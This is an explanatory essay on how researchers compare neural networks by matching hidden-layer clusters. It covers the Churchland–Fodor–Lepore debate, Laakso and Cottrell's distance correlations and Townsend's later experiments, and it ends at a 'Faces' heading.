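# Comparing neural networks through matching clusters in their hidden layers

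## Hidden layers, clusters and the problem of matching them

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, joined by connections of different strengths, that learns from examples. Training often sorts the network's internal activity into groups, so that inputs the network treats alike produce nearly the same activity. A second network trained for the same job will often form groups too. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have asked whether a group in one network has a counterpart in the other and, if so, whether the two stand for the same thing. The question goes back to a dispute in the philosophy of mind in the early 1990s. It is hard to answer because the obvious way of pairing the groups assumes the answer.

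### Units, weights and training

Most networks in the early debate had three layers. Units in the input layer take their activity from whatever the researcher presents, units in the output layer give the answer, and a hidden layer lies between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex, with one input unit for each pixel's brightness and two output units, one for male and one for female.

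Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number. A hidden unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and passes the total, E, through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. A common choice in the 1980s was 1 / (1 + e^(−E)), which is close to 0 when E is very negative and close to 1 when E is large. Output units do the same with the activity of the hidden units. The weights, together with an adjustable threshold for each unit, determine how the network responds to any input.

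The weights start as small random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. The program presents an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and measures the error, usually as the sum of the squared differences across the output units. It then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run repeats this procedure, called backpropagation, many times. Because the correct answers specify values only for the output units, the hidden units end up doing whatever helped to reduce the error, and researchers have to find out afterwards what that was.

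### Activation space and clusters

One way to find out is to treat a layer's activity as a position. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to sort samples into five colours based on how strongly each sample reflected different wavelengths of light. Each sample produces three numbers at the hidden layer, one per unit, which together specify a point in a three-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. If activity runs from 0 to 1, all the points lie inside a cube. A layer of 80 units needs 80 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

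Distance is usually measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two points on each unit. In an invented example, two red samples land at (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and two blue ones at (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.7). The reds are 0.14 apart and the blues 0.22, while the closest red and blue are 0.93 apart.

A cluster is a group of points that lie close together relative to the other points. Shea (2003) points out in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that closeness is measured against the spread of points in a given layer, not by a fixed distance, and that the edges of a cluster may be vague. Closeness matters because the weights leading out of the layer stay fixed after training, so neighbouring points produce similar activity in the output units. In Townsend's network,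 the samples of each colour end up in their own region.

Hierarchical cluster analysis finds such groups without anyone having to see the space. It starts with each point as its own group and repeatedly joins the two nearest groups until only one remains. This requires a rule for measuring the distance between groups. One such rule, complete linkage, uses the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. In the invented example, the reds join at 0.14, the blues join at 0.22, and the two pairs join at 1.24. The result is a tree, or dendrogram, in which the height of each join shows the distance at which it happened. Any set of points produces a tree, even if they are evenly scattered, so the evidence for two clusters here is the large gap between 0.22 and 1.24.

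### NETtalk

The best-known early use of this method is on NETtalk, a network that reads English aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, fed it text seven letters at a time and trained it to output the sound of the middle letter. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Early in training it used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. The version they analysed got 95% of the sounds right on a list of 1,000 common words.

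The network could not have done this by storing a dictionary, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that its weights held about 80,000 bits of information, against nearly 2,000,000 for the 20,012-word dictionary the word list came from. A somewhat larger network, trained on only the 1,000 listed words, got 77% of the sounds in the full dictionary right. So the networks had learned regularities of some sort, and the hidden layer was the place to look for them.

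One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Because single units gave an incomplete picture, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activity of the whole hidden layer for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". The result was 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. Cluster analysis of these points produced a tree whose topmost division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Lower down, the tree grouped vowels mainly by letter and consonants more by similarity of sound.

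This result is easy to overstate. In the original paper, NETtalk's output units stand for features of articulation, such as voicing or tongue position, plus a few for stress and syllable boundaries. No unit stands for "vowel", but the units for vowel height are active almost exclusively for vowels, as are those for stress. The training targets therefore already partly reflected the division found in the hidden layer. Shea's thesis instead describes one output unit per phoneme (an elementary speech sound), which would mean the targets contained no hint that vowels belong together. The averaging also limits the result, because it shows how typical activity for different letter-sound pairs compares but not how tightly individual cases gather around each average.

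### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the content of a state from its vehicle, and saying that NETtalk's hidden layer "represents vowels" conflates the two. The content is what the state represents, for instance that the current letter is a vowel, or that the sample shown is red. The vehicle is the internal state that carries the content, identified without mentioning that content. "Red" and "rouge" are different vehicles with the same content. The letters p-a-i-n are a single vehicle with different contents in English and in French, where they mean "bread". In the three-unit example, "activity close to (0.85, 0.15, 0.2)" specifies a vehicle, and someone could check whether the network was in that state without knowing what the state meant.

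Representational content also requires more than correlation. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, observes that the activity of NETtalk's hidden units varied with the text even before training, so in a thin sense the units carried information about it. But the weights were still random, so this correlation is no reason to say that the units represented vowels. Philosophers disagree about what else is required. One common mark of content is that a state with content can be wrong. For example, if an orange sample lands in the red cluster, the network has misrepresented the sample.

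It is also not obvious which internal states are the vehicles of content. On the microfeature view, each hidden unit has its own content and a pattern of activity combines these contents, while Shea takes the clusters to be the vehicles.

### Why units do not pair off

Comparing two networks is hard because unit 17 in one almost never does the same job as unit 17 in the other. Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew the starting weights at random, between −0.3 and 0.3, because hidden units that started with identical weights would all receive identical corrections and stay identical. Which unit ends up doing which job depends on those random weights and on the order of the training examples.

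Hidden units are hard to match between networks partly because their order is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units in a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 80 units therefore has about 7 × 10^118 equivalent orderings. If two networks differed only in the order of their units, a clever enough search could match them.

Networks can also differ in how they spread the same distinction across their hidden units. Suppose that in one network red and green samples differ by 0.8 on the first unit and not at all on the others, while in a second network they differ by 0.57 on each of the first two units. The distance between red and green is about 0.8 in both networks, but no unit in the second separates them the way the first unit does in the first network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found something similar. They could work out what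 some hidden units did within one network, but they could not find units with the same function in different networks. They give no figure for how far the units failed to correspond, and the finding concerns small networks of the 1980s.

Differences in size also make matching harder, since a layer of three units cannot be matched one to one with a layer of ten. Townsend notes that comparing weights directly also requires networks of the same size, and that the result is hard to interpret even then. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they test a model against a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) explain in *Representational Similarity Analysis* that someone first has to specify which units of the model correspond to which channels of the recording, such as single cells.

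Clusters look more promising. The distance between two points is a sum over all the units, so renumbering the units doesn't change it, and the definition of a cluster doesn't require two layers to be the same size. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated their analysis on three networks with different random starts. The weights were completely different, but the cluster trees had the same main branches, with some differences in detail.

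### The circularity problem

The branches could be matched across the three networks because the tips of each tree were labelled with letter-sound pairs, and the labels were the same for all three. Without the labels, each tree would still have a large division at the top, but we would need another way to tell which side of one division corresponds to which side of another.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) asked how anyone can tell when two networks with different weights, and perhaps different numbers of units, represent their inputs in the same way. They were replying to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued in 1992 that trying to say when two representational spaces are the same leads back to the old problem of saying when two meanings are the same.

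Matching clusters poses a dilemma. A researcher might match two clusters because both mean red. This is circular matching, and it provides no evidence that both clusters mean red, because the researcher assumed this in order to match them. The researcher could instead match clusters by a criterion that doesn't refer to meaning. This avoids the circularity, but the researcher then needs a reason to think that clusters matched in this way also share a content.

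Two clusters can contain the same inputs but track different properties. Shea's thesis retells an old story that illustrates this. Researchers trained a network to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks, and it did well until they tried it on a new batch, where it failed badly. The tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. The researchers never published the case, so it is safer as an illustration than as evidence. If a second network, trained on the same photographs, had learned to recognize the shapes of tanks, each network could have a cluster containing exactly the tank photographs. A matching based on which photographs each cluster contains would pair the two, although one tracks tanks and the other tracks morning light.

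Researchers still disagree about what should replace meaning as the basis for matching clusters. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay on comparing brains and AI models, describes what it means for two neural systems to be alike as an open question, and describes a glut of competing measures. There are four main candidates for the basis of a match. The first is shared inputs, where two clusters correspond if the same samples fall into both. The second is relational structure, where clusters correspond if they occupy the same place in their own networks' patterns of distances. Laakso and Cottrell set out to measure this by correlating one network's distances with the other's. The third is the effect a cluster has on what the network does next. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) hold that calling neural activity a representation already implies that it is used in this way, which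 experimenters can test by altering the activity and watching the behaviour. The fourth is causal history, where clusters correspond if training produced them because they kept track of the same feature of the samples, an idea Shea applies to NETtalk's vowels and consonants.

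## The argument that activation spaces cannot show sameness of meaning

From the late 1980s, Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argued that concepts are positions in an activation space and that nearby positions are similar in meaning. Fodor and Lepore answered that nobody can compare positions in two people's spaces without first knowing that the spaces mean the same. The exchange continued until at least 2007, and much of it concerned the broader question of what a theory of meaning is for. Some of the arguments apply directly to matching clusters, but others are barely relevant to it.

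### Concepts as positions in a space

Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, contrasts his own view, state-space semantics, with the language-of-thought view, on which concepts are word-like items in an internal language. In state-space semantics, a concept is a point, a region or a path in the activation space of some population of neurons, though Churchland mostly has regions in mind. The activity patterns that dogs produce fall inside one region, with the patterns for odd-looking dogs near its edge and the prototype, a typical dog, at the centre. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, draw this as a space cut in two by a curved surface, with one prototype on each side.

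Churchland illustrated the idea for beginners with a space of faces whose three dimensions were nose width, eye separation and mouth fullness. Faces that look alike have neighbouring points in this space. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, say this is close to the traditional idea of a concept as a bundle of features, except that the features now come in degrees. Psychologists had worked with such spaces decades earlier and, according to Fodor and Lepore, most of them abandoned the approach.

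Churchland needed a measure of similarity because he is a holist about meaning. He thinks that a person's beliefs about dogs help determine what that person's concept of a dog is. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, describes the problem with this view. If the content of each state depends on all the others, two believers will hardly ever share a state with the same content, and psychology will have almost nothing to generalize about. One could avoid this problem by separating the beliefs that belong to the meaning of "dog" from those that merely happen to be true of dogs, but both sides accept the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that no principled line divides them. Similarity seems to offer an easier solution, since two people's concepts could be close enough for practical purposes without being identical. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, gave roughly this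 reply to Fodor and Lepore, granting that holism has the problems they describe in principle but maintaining that it avoids them in practice.

### The 1992 objection

Fodor and Lepore argued against the proposal in their 1992 book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*. João Fonseca reconstructs their argument in *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, a Portuguese study of the whole exchange.

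Suppose Anna's concept of a dog and Ben's are similar because they occupy similar positions. Positions can be compared only within one space, because the coordinates (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) mean different things in Anna's space and Ben's if the axes differ. So Anna and Ben must have the same space, with the same dimensions. But the dimensions of the face space stand for properties such as nose width, so two dimensions are the same only if they stand for the same property. The comparison therefore requires sameness of content, which similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

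Fodor and Lepore saw one way to avoid this conclusion, which was to make all the dimensions simple sensory properties. Two creatures would then share a space if their sense organs were alike in every detail. Fodor and Lepore thought this would commit Churchland to an old and discredited form of empiricism, in which people build all their concepts out of sensations. According to Fonseca, Churchland came to see that it would not help anyway, because no two people would ever share a space. People differ in how many sensory neurons they have and in what makes those neurons fire.

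Another difficulty is that someone has to decide which properties serve as dimensions and which concepts get positions on them. We might place the concept of an apple in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or the concept of red in a space of fruits, because apples are a good example of it. A further difficulty is that people know different things. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. One person's space then has a dimension that the other's lacks, and the geometry provides no rule for comparing positions across the two.

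The 1992 argument succeeds as an objection to comparing coordinates, and it applies to networks too. A researcher who paired two clusters because both lie near (0.85, 0.15, 0.2) would be assuming that the first unit does the same job in both networks, and there is no reason to assume this when the networks were trained separately. The argument is much weaker against a comparison that doesn't use the axes.

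### Churchland's answer of 1998

In *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity*, Churchland dropped the view that a point's content depends on its position relative to the axes of the space. In the new position, which Shea quotes, a point gets its content from its place relative to all the other contentful points in the space, together with its causal relations to stable, objective features of the environment. In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, Churchland compares this with a road map. A town's distance from everything else on the map matters, but its grid reference has no geographical significance by itself, since the printer could have turned the whole road system by 45 degrees.

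His example is a pair of imaginary networks that sort photographs of faces into four families, among them the Hatfields and the McCoys. In each network, the hidden layer forms four prototypes, which are the corners of an irregular tetrahedron. The two tetrahedra differ in position and orientation, but their edges have the same lengths. Four points never need more than three dimensions, so a tetrahedron in a layer of 80 units can be compared even with one in a layer of three.

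Churchland also gave a formula for cases where the shapes are not quite the same. Take the distance AB between two prototypes in one network and the distance A′B′ between their counterparts in the other, divide the difference by the sum, average over all the pairs, and subtract the result from 1:

SIM = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

In a made-up example with three prototypes, the distances are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first network and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. The three fractions are 0, 0 and 0.33. Their average is 0.11, so the score is 0.89.

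This measure is sensitive to size as well as shape. If one tetrahedron has exactly the shape of the other but is twice the size, every fraction is one third and the score is only 0.67. Low scores are also rare. Churchland suggests that two frameworks are close to untranslatable if their best match scores no better than about one-half. But two lists of distances drawn uniformly at random between zero and a common maximum would still score about 0.61 on average. A score is therefore evidence only when compared with the score expected by chance.

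A more serious problem is how the corners get paired. The formula requires each corner of one tetrahedron to be paired with a corner of the other. In 1998 Churchland paired them by what caused them, so the Hatfield corner in one network went with the Hatfield corner in the other. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected to this, and in *Neurosemantics* Churchland concedes that it looks like cheating. He concedes the same about Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, whose points had been paired by the colour that produced them.

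A researcher can record which photograph produced a point without knowing what the network represents it as, so pairing points by their causes is not circular in the most obvious sense. But on Churchland's own account, content is determined by two things: causal relations to the environment and the arrangement of the points. Pairing by causes builds in the first before anything is measured, so a high score is evidence only about the second. By 2007 Churchland had dropped the causal condition on sameness of meaning and proposed to find the pairing from the distances between points alone.

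### Whether similarity can replace identity

In the first half of the 1999 paper, Fodor and Lepore grant, for the sake of argument, that someone has found a good measure of similar content. They then name four purposes of a theory of meaning and argue that similarity serves none of them.

One job of a theory of meaning is to specify when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead, and a traditional theory explains this by taking "is dead" to express the property of being dead. A theory based on similarity would presumably assign the phrase a range of properties close to being dead. Lying comatose on one's deathbed is close to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" would be false if Nixon were in that state. Critics argue that appealing to approximate truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats and it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

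This argument limits how researchers may use a similarity score, but they can still match clusters. They can claim that two clusters both represent red and offer the score as evidence. A network that puts an orange sample in either cluster has then made a mistake. If researchers could claim only that the second cluster represents something similar to what the first one does, orange might be similar enough, and they couldn't tell whether the network had made a mistake.

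Another job is to explain how the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat". Fodor and Lepore argue that this explanation fails if words contribute only something similar to their usual meaning. "Cat" is similar to part of "the leopard is on the mat", since both concern felines, and that sentence is similar in part to "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" is not similar to any part of the explosion sentence. The example is more about chains of resemblance than about phrases, because the leopard sentence is not a part of the explosion sentence. But it shows how small shifts in meaning could add up if every step of building a sentence introduced one.

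The point about composition doesn't apply to a network that sorts colour samples, because it builds no phrases, but the point about chains applies once there are more than two networks. Suppose a researcher matches two clusters of 100 samples whenever they share at least 80. Cluster A in one network can then match B in a second, and B can match C in a third, although A and C share only 60 samples and so do not match. A group of networks may therefore have no consistent set of shared clusters, even if each network's clusters match those of the next.

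Translation, the third job, matters least here. A translator of natural languages must handle infinitely many sentences with a finite set of rules, so the argument from composition applies again. But translating between two networks that each have five colour clusters takes only a dictionary of five entries.

Finally, explanations of what people do rely on sameness of meaning. If Marilyn wants a diamond and believes that the box contains one, she will open the box. This explanation works because what she wants is what she believes is in the box. It fails if she believes the box contains something merely similar, such as an imitation diamond. Fodor and Lepore add that much of cognition exists to react very differently to situations that are nearly alike, such as a landscape with a tiger and the same landscape without one.

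The tiger example is a problem for comparisons based on distance. Neighbouring points in a hidden layer usually lead to the same output, but two points just either side of a boundary do not. Two networks could therefore score as almost the same when averaged over thousands of pairs of samples, yet disagree about the few cases where disagreement has serious consequences. Anyone who wants to use a match to explain behaviour also has to look at the outputs.

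All four arguments rest on the general principle that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and it can matter which. If we replaced nose width in the face space with the weight of the face's owner, different faces would become neighbours. Comparisons of clusters can specify the respect as relative distance among the points that a given set of samples produces, calculated by a given rule. The result then holds only for those samples and that rule, and it remains to be shown that similarity in this respect has anything to do with content.

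Churchland might not have minded losing the four jobs. In 1996 he wrote that his approach was not meant to solve Fodor and Lepore's language-centred problem. Fodor and Lepore expected this kind of answer, and called the offer to swap the old problems for unspecified new ones "a pig in a poke".

Fonseca thinks the two sides were largely discussing different things, because Churchland was describing a kind of representation that humans share with very simple animals, while Fodor and Lepore wanted a theory of words and thoughts. Fonseca also thinks Churchland kept claiming more for his account than it could support. A network of this sort only reacts to its current input. It cannot activate its dog pattern when no dog is present, whereas a person can think about absent dogs, so Fonseca denies that its patterns are concepts. If he is right, matching clusters do not give two networks a shared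 concept, although the clusters might still have the same, more primitive content.

### Units and properties

The main charge in the second half of the 1999 paper is that Churchland confused semantic spaces, where each dimension is a property such as nose width, with neural (activation) spaces, where each dimension is a neuron. Fodor and Lepore had asked how people whose semantic spaces differ can have similar concepts, but Churchland replied with a way of comparing neural spaces of different sizes.

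Fodor and Lepore grant for the sake of argument that Churchland has a perfect method for pairing regions of one neural space with regions of another, so that paired regions always contain neurologically similar states. He would still need an argument that the paired states have similar content. They add that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, doesn't provide that argument. It may imply that two brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content, but regions in brains of different sizes are counterparts only according to someone's scheme for pairing them.

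Churchland has a good reply to the accusation of confusion. He used the nose-width diagram for teaching, and he goes on to say in the same 1995 book that real networks are nothing like it. In a face-recognition network that Cottrell built, each of the 80 hidden units responds most strongly to a vaguely face-like pattern spread over the whole 64-by-64-pixel image, so no unit stands for noses. The similarity measure compares an abstract pattern that affects what the system does, which is at least the right sort of thing for content to depend on. It doesn't compare brains as such, since two individuals could differ in every synapse and by billions of neurons and still get a perfect score.

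He grants that the link between this pattern and meaning needs to be justified, and offers evidence from the same network. Male and female faces occupied separate regions, with mannish women and effeminate men close to the border. When the network was given a photograph of a woman called Mary with a fifth of her face covered, its hidden layer produced a pattern for the whole face, including a fair approximation of her eyes.

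The arrangement in Cottrell's network holds a good deal of information about faces, but Fodor and Lepore asked for a reason to believe that the same arrangement in a different network has the same content. Results from a single network cannot provide one. Four makes of car might produce the same tetrahedron in one network as four families do in another. In 1998 Churchland could say that the contents differ because the causes do. On the 2007 account, geometry alone determines sameness of meaning, so the car network and the face network would mean the same. Such coincidences become less likely as the number of points grows, but a lower probability does not answer the philosophical question. Of all the objections in the 1999 paper, this one applies most strongly to matching clusters.

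Fodor and Lepore go on to doubt that the method works even for brain states. Suppose a pattern across a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons were in a bigger brain, with their connections to one another intact, the pattern may no longer have that function, or any function, because that depends on what else the neurons are connected to. Similarly, clusters in two networks might contain exactly the same samples, but the later layers of one network might ignore its cluster. Comparing distances within a layer cannot detect this, so experiments that interfere with the clusters are needed.

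### Rocks, and networks with extra distinctions

Fodor and Lepore argue that content is not preserved when a semantic space is embedded in a larger one. They imagine a person whose space has only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. This person's concept ROCK is a region in that space. A second person places rocks identically on those dimensions but also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The second person might also have a dimension for abstractness and think that rocks are about as abstract as numbers. Few people would call the two concepts similar, even though the first space fits inside the second.

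Shea replies that the objection assumes each hidden unit is a semantic dimension, as the microfeature view does. If every unit stood for a property, adding a unit would add a property, and layers of different sizes could never have states with the same content. But a larger layer may spread the same distinctions over more units. Shea treats the clusters, rather than the units, as the dimensions that matter for content, and two layers with different numbers of units can sort samples into the same clusters.

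Shea is right about this, and Fodor and Lepore's own distinction supports him. The rock example adds a dimension to a semantic space, so if neural dimensions are not semantic dimensions, it does not show that adding neurons changes content. Shea is less convincing when he suggests that the whole objection comes from the microfeature view, because one can demand an argument that matched neural states have matched contents without holding that view.

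A version of the rock example still causes trouble for Churchland. Two networks might both have clusters for red, yellow, green, blue and purple, at the same distances from one another, while the second also has a cluster for brown. Churchland says that the content of a point depends on its place among all the other contentful points, and in the second network red also has a place relative to brown. Either red means something different there, in which case networks would rarely share any content, or brown makes no difference to what red means. A researcher can compare the five shared clusters and leave out brown, which may be sensible in practice, but this means deciding which relations are part of the meaning of red and which are incidental. Churchland and his critics agreed that nobody could make that distinction. The difficulty affects any method that infers content from relational structure.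 It does not arise for Shea's theory, in which a cluster's relations to other clusters are not part of its content.

### Identity as the limiting case

Shea also responds to the objection that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content. He agrees that calling two contents similar would be incoherent if no two contents could be the same, but holists don't have to claim that. They hold that the conditions for identity are almost never met in practice, so they want a measure of similarity for everyday use. On Laakso and Cottrell's measure, identity would be a score of +1. In Shea's example, two networks would reach this score if they had the same architecture and starting weights and were trained on the same samples in the same order for the same number of rounds.

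Two such networks would be copies of each other, so the example is an easy case, but it shows that a graded measure allows for identity at the top of its scale. It does not answer the argument about the four jobs, because Fodor and Lepore could accept that identity is possible and still deny that anything short of it explains much. As Shea describes the measure, it compares how pairs of samples are ordered in each network, from closest to furthest apart. A score of +1 therefore means that the rankings agree, which is possible even if the distances differ.

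Laakso and Cottrell restricted their method to networks that learned from the same samples and give the same outputs for them. Shea relies on this restriction to connect clusters to content. When such networks have corresponding clusters, he sees no basis for assigning those clusters different contents. This is the kind of argument that Fodor and Lepore said was missing, although it applies only to networks with a shared training history. The story of the camouflaged tanks suggests a possible exception even for these networks, because two networks can agree on every training sample and still track different properties.

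## Experiments on small networks trained for the same task

Fodor and Lepore objected that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces share their dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell replied with a measurement that uses only the distances between the same samples in each network, without referring to the dimensions. In 1998 they applied it to about 60 small networks that name colours. Townsend later reran their colour experiments, got similar results, and then trained about 900 more networks on faces and colours.

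### Correlating two lists of distances

The researcher shows the same m samples to both networks and records the hidden layer's activity for each one. Within each network, the researcher then calculates the straight-line distance between the activities for every pair of samples. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network, or 196,251 for 627 samples. The two lists have the same length even if the layers have different numbers of units, and they are in the same order, so each distance in one list corresponds to the distance between the same two samples in the other.

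The score is the ordinary correlation between the lists. If d stands for a distance in the first network, e for the matching distance in the second, and d̄ and ē for the two averages, then

r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²)

It is +1 when the distances in one network increase linearly with those in the other, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when one set decreases linearly as the other increases.

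Here is an invented case with three samples, a network with two hidden units and another with three:

| Sample | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Yellow | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Blue | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.7) |

Red and yellow are 0.3 apart in both networks. Yellow and blue are 0.4 apart in A and 0.42 in B, and red and blue are 0.5 apart in A and 0.7 in B. The average distance is 0.4 in A and 0.47 in B. Subtracting the averages leaves −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for A, and −0.17, −0.05 and 0.23 for B. The products of these differences add up to 0.04, and the denominator of the correlation formula is 0.041, so the correlation is 0.98. Three distances are too few to prove anything, but the calculation is the same for 196,251 distances.

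Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in a space doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't affect the score. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every distance in one network doesn't change the score either. This avoids one of the problems with Churchland's formula, which penalizes differences in size.

Correlation also misses some differences, because it ignores any constant added to every distance. For example, the sides of a right triangle with lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 correlate perfectly with those of a nearly equilateral triangle with lengths 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Doubling the activity of one hidden unit and halving its outgoing weights can also change the score, because it alters the distances, even though every output stays the same.

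The order of the lists matters a great deal. If someone mistakenly swaps the labels on B's yellow and blue points, the correlation falls from 0.98 to −0.98, even though neither network has changed. The value from Churchland's formula falls only from 0.93 to 0.77. Townsend tested both measures on simple arrangements of points, found that they can give inconsistent results, and preferred the correlation because it responded better to differences in structure.

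### The colour networks of 1998

Laakso and Cottrell used measurements of the light reflected by 627 colour samples, each red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The original data had 61 readings per sample, taken every 5 nanometres across the visible spectrum. In their first experiment, they kept 12 of the readings for each sample and presented them to networks in different ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species.

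The "real" encoding used 12 input units, each with a value between 0 and 1. The binary encoding wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 units. The Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units as a bump of activity, which took 60. The sequential encoding replaced the readings with the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

For each encoding, they trained five networks with different random starting weights. All 20 networks had three hidden units and five output units, one per colour. They trained the networks on 523 of the samples and used the other 104 to decide when to stop.

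Among networks with the same encoding, every distance correlation was above 0.87. The binary, real and Gaussian networks also correlated with one another at above 0.8, although their input layers had very different numbers of units. Their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

The results across encodings are less impressive than they look, because the inputs to three of the "species" already carried similar information. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to be quite different, because cluster trees of the raw inputs mixed greens with other colours. But when they applied their measure to the inputs, the real and Gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1, and the binary encoding correlated with each of them at about 0.6. There was therefore little difference between the real and Gaussian encodings for training to remove. The binary networks are better evidence,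 since training raised the agreement from about 0.6 to more than 0.8.

Only the sequential encoding was almost uncorrelated with the others at the input. Even it carried some information about colour, because the list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. But distances in the encoding did not reliably match distances in the list. Samples 459 and 460 are neighbours in the list but about 0.9 apart in the encoding, because the last digit drops from 9 to 0, while samples 245 and 345 are 100 places apart in the list but only 0.1 apart in the encoding.

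### Varying the number of hidden units

The second experiment used the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variant of the sequential encoding. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. The rest agreed closely regardless of size, with an average correlation of 0.934 for each encoding. Ten networks with five hidden units and different starting weights averaged 0.929 on the real encoding, and another ten averaged 0.944 on the sequential encoding.

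Distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances in the input at only 0.232 on average for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the networks were not simply copying their inputs. If two networks each correlated with the input at 0.232 and had nothing else in common, we would expect them to correlate with each other at about 0.232 × 0.232, or 0.05. Nearly all the agreement between networks must therefore come from training, which reworked the inputs in a similar way each time. This is the strongest result in the paper, and it shows that layers of different sizes can be compared.

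But networks trained on the real encoding correlated with those trained on the sequential encoding at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the likely cause was shorter training. In the first experiment, training could run for up to 10,000 cycles and stopped early only after a long stretch without improvement. In the second, it stopped after 50 cycles without improvement, provided the network had completed at least 500. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in the number of readings and the order in which networks saw the samples, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

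Whatever the cause, both groups had learned to put the same five labels on the same samples, and networks within each group had almost identical relational structures. But learning the same categories was not enough to produce the same structure when the inputs were very different. Laakso and Cottrell conclude that their measure works regardless of how the inputs are encoded. This is true in that one can calculate it for any encoding, but networks trained on very different encodings did not have the same structure.

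They published a longer version, *Content and Cluster Analysis*, in 2000, and later accounts disagree about which statistic it used. Shea describes Guttman's point alienation, which compares only rankings, while Townsend describes the ordinary correlation coefficient. Guttman's measure would give the three colours in the invented example a perfect score of 1, because in both networks red and yellow are the closest pair and red and blue are the furthest apart.

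The main findings seem to have changed little between the two papers. Townsend gives the correlations within an encoding as above 0.9 in the 2000 version, compared with above 0.87 in the 1998 paper, and the sequential networks are still the exception.

### Separating three kinds of agreement

Two networks can be similar in which samples they group together, in how they arrange the groups, or in how they arrange the samples within each group. A correlation over all the samples combines all three, so Townsend calculated two more scores. One uses only the average point of each category, which Churchland would call its prototype. The other uses only distances between samples of the same category.

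The face networks learned to name the person in a photograph. Townsend used two collections, CAFE, with 8 photographs each of 10 people, and one from Yale, with 11 each of 15 people. Each collection had 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller networks, five of each size from 5 to 25 units. Accuracy on photographs left out of training was between 91% and 99%, although each CAFE network was tested on only eight photographs.

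The colour networks used the same 627 samples as in 1998. These are chips from the Munsell system, a standard scheme for describing colours as people see them. A second dataset had 1,269 chips, with 421 readings for each chip and ten hues instead of five. Some networks learned to identify a chip's hue, others its lightness and others its saturation. There were 660 networks in all, each with 2 to 25 hidden units.

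The table gives the average correlation between pairs of networks trained for the same task. Each cell has two figures. For faces, the first is for CAFE and the second is for Yale. For colours, the first is for the smaller dataset and the second is for the larger one.

| Networks in Townsend's experiments | All samples | Category averages | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 80 hidden units | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.66, 0.87 |
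| Faces, 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.07, 0.07 | under 0.1, 0.23 |
| Hue | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.66, 0.60 |
| Lightness | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.60, 0.48 |
| Saturation | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81, 0.77 |

### Faces

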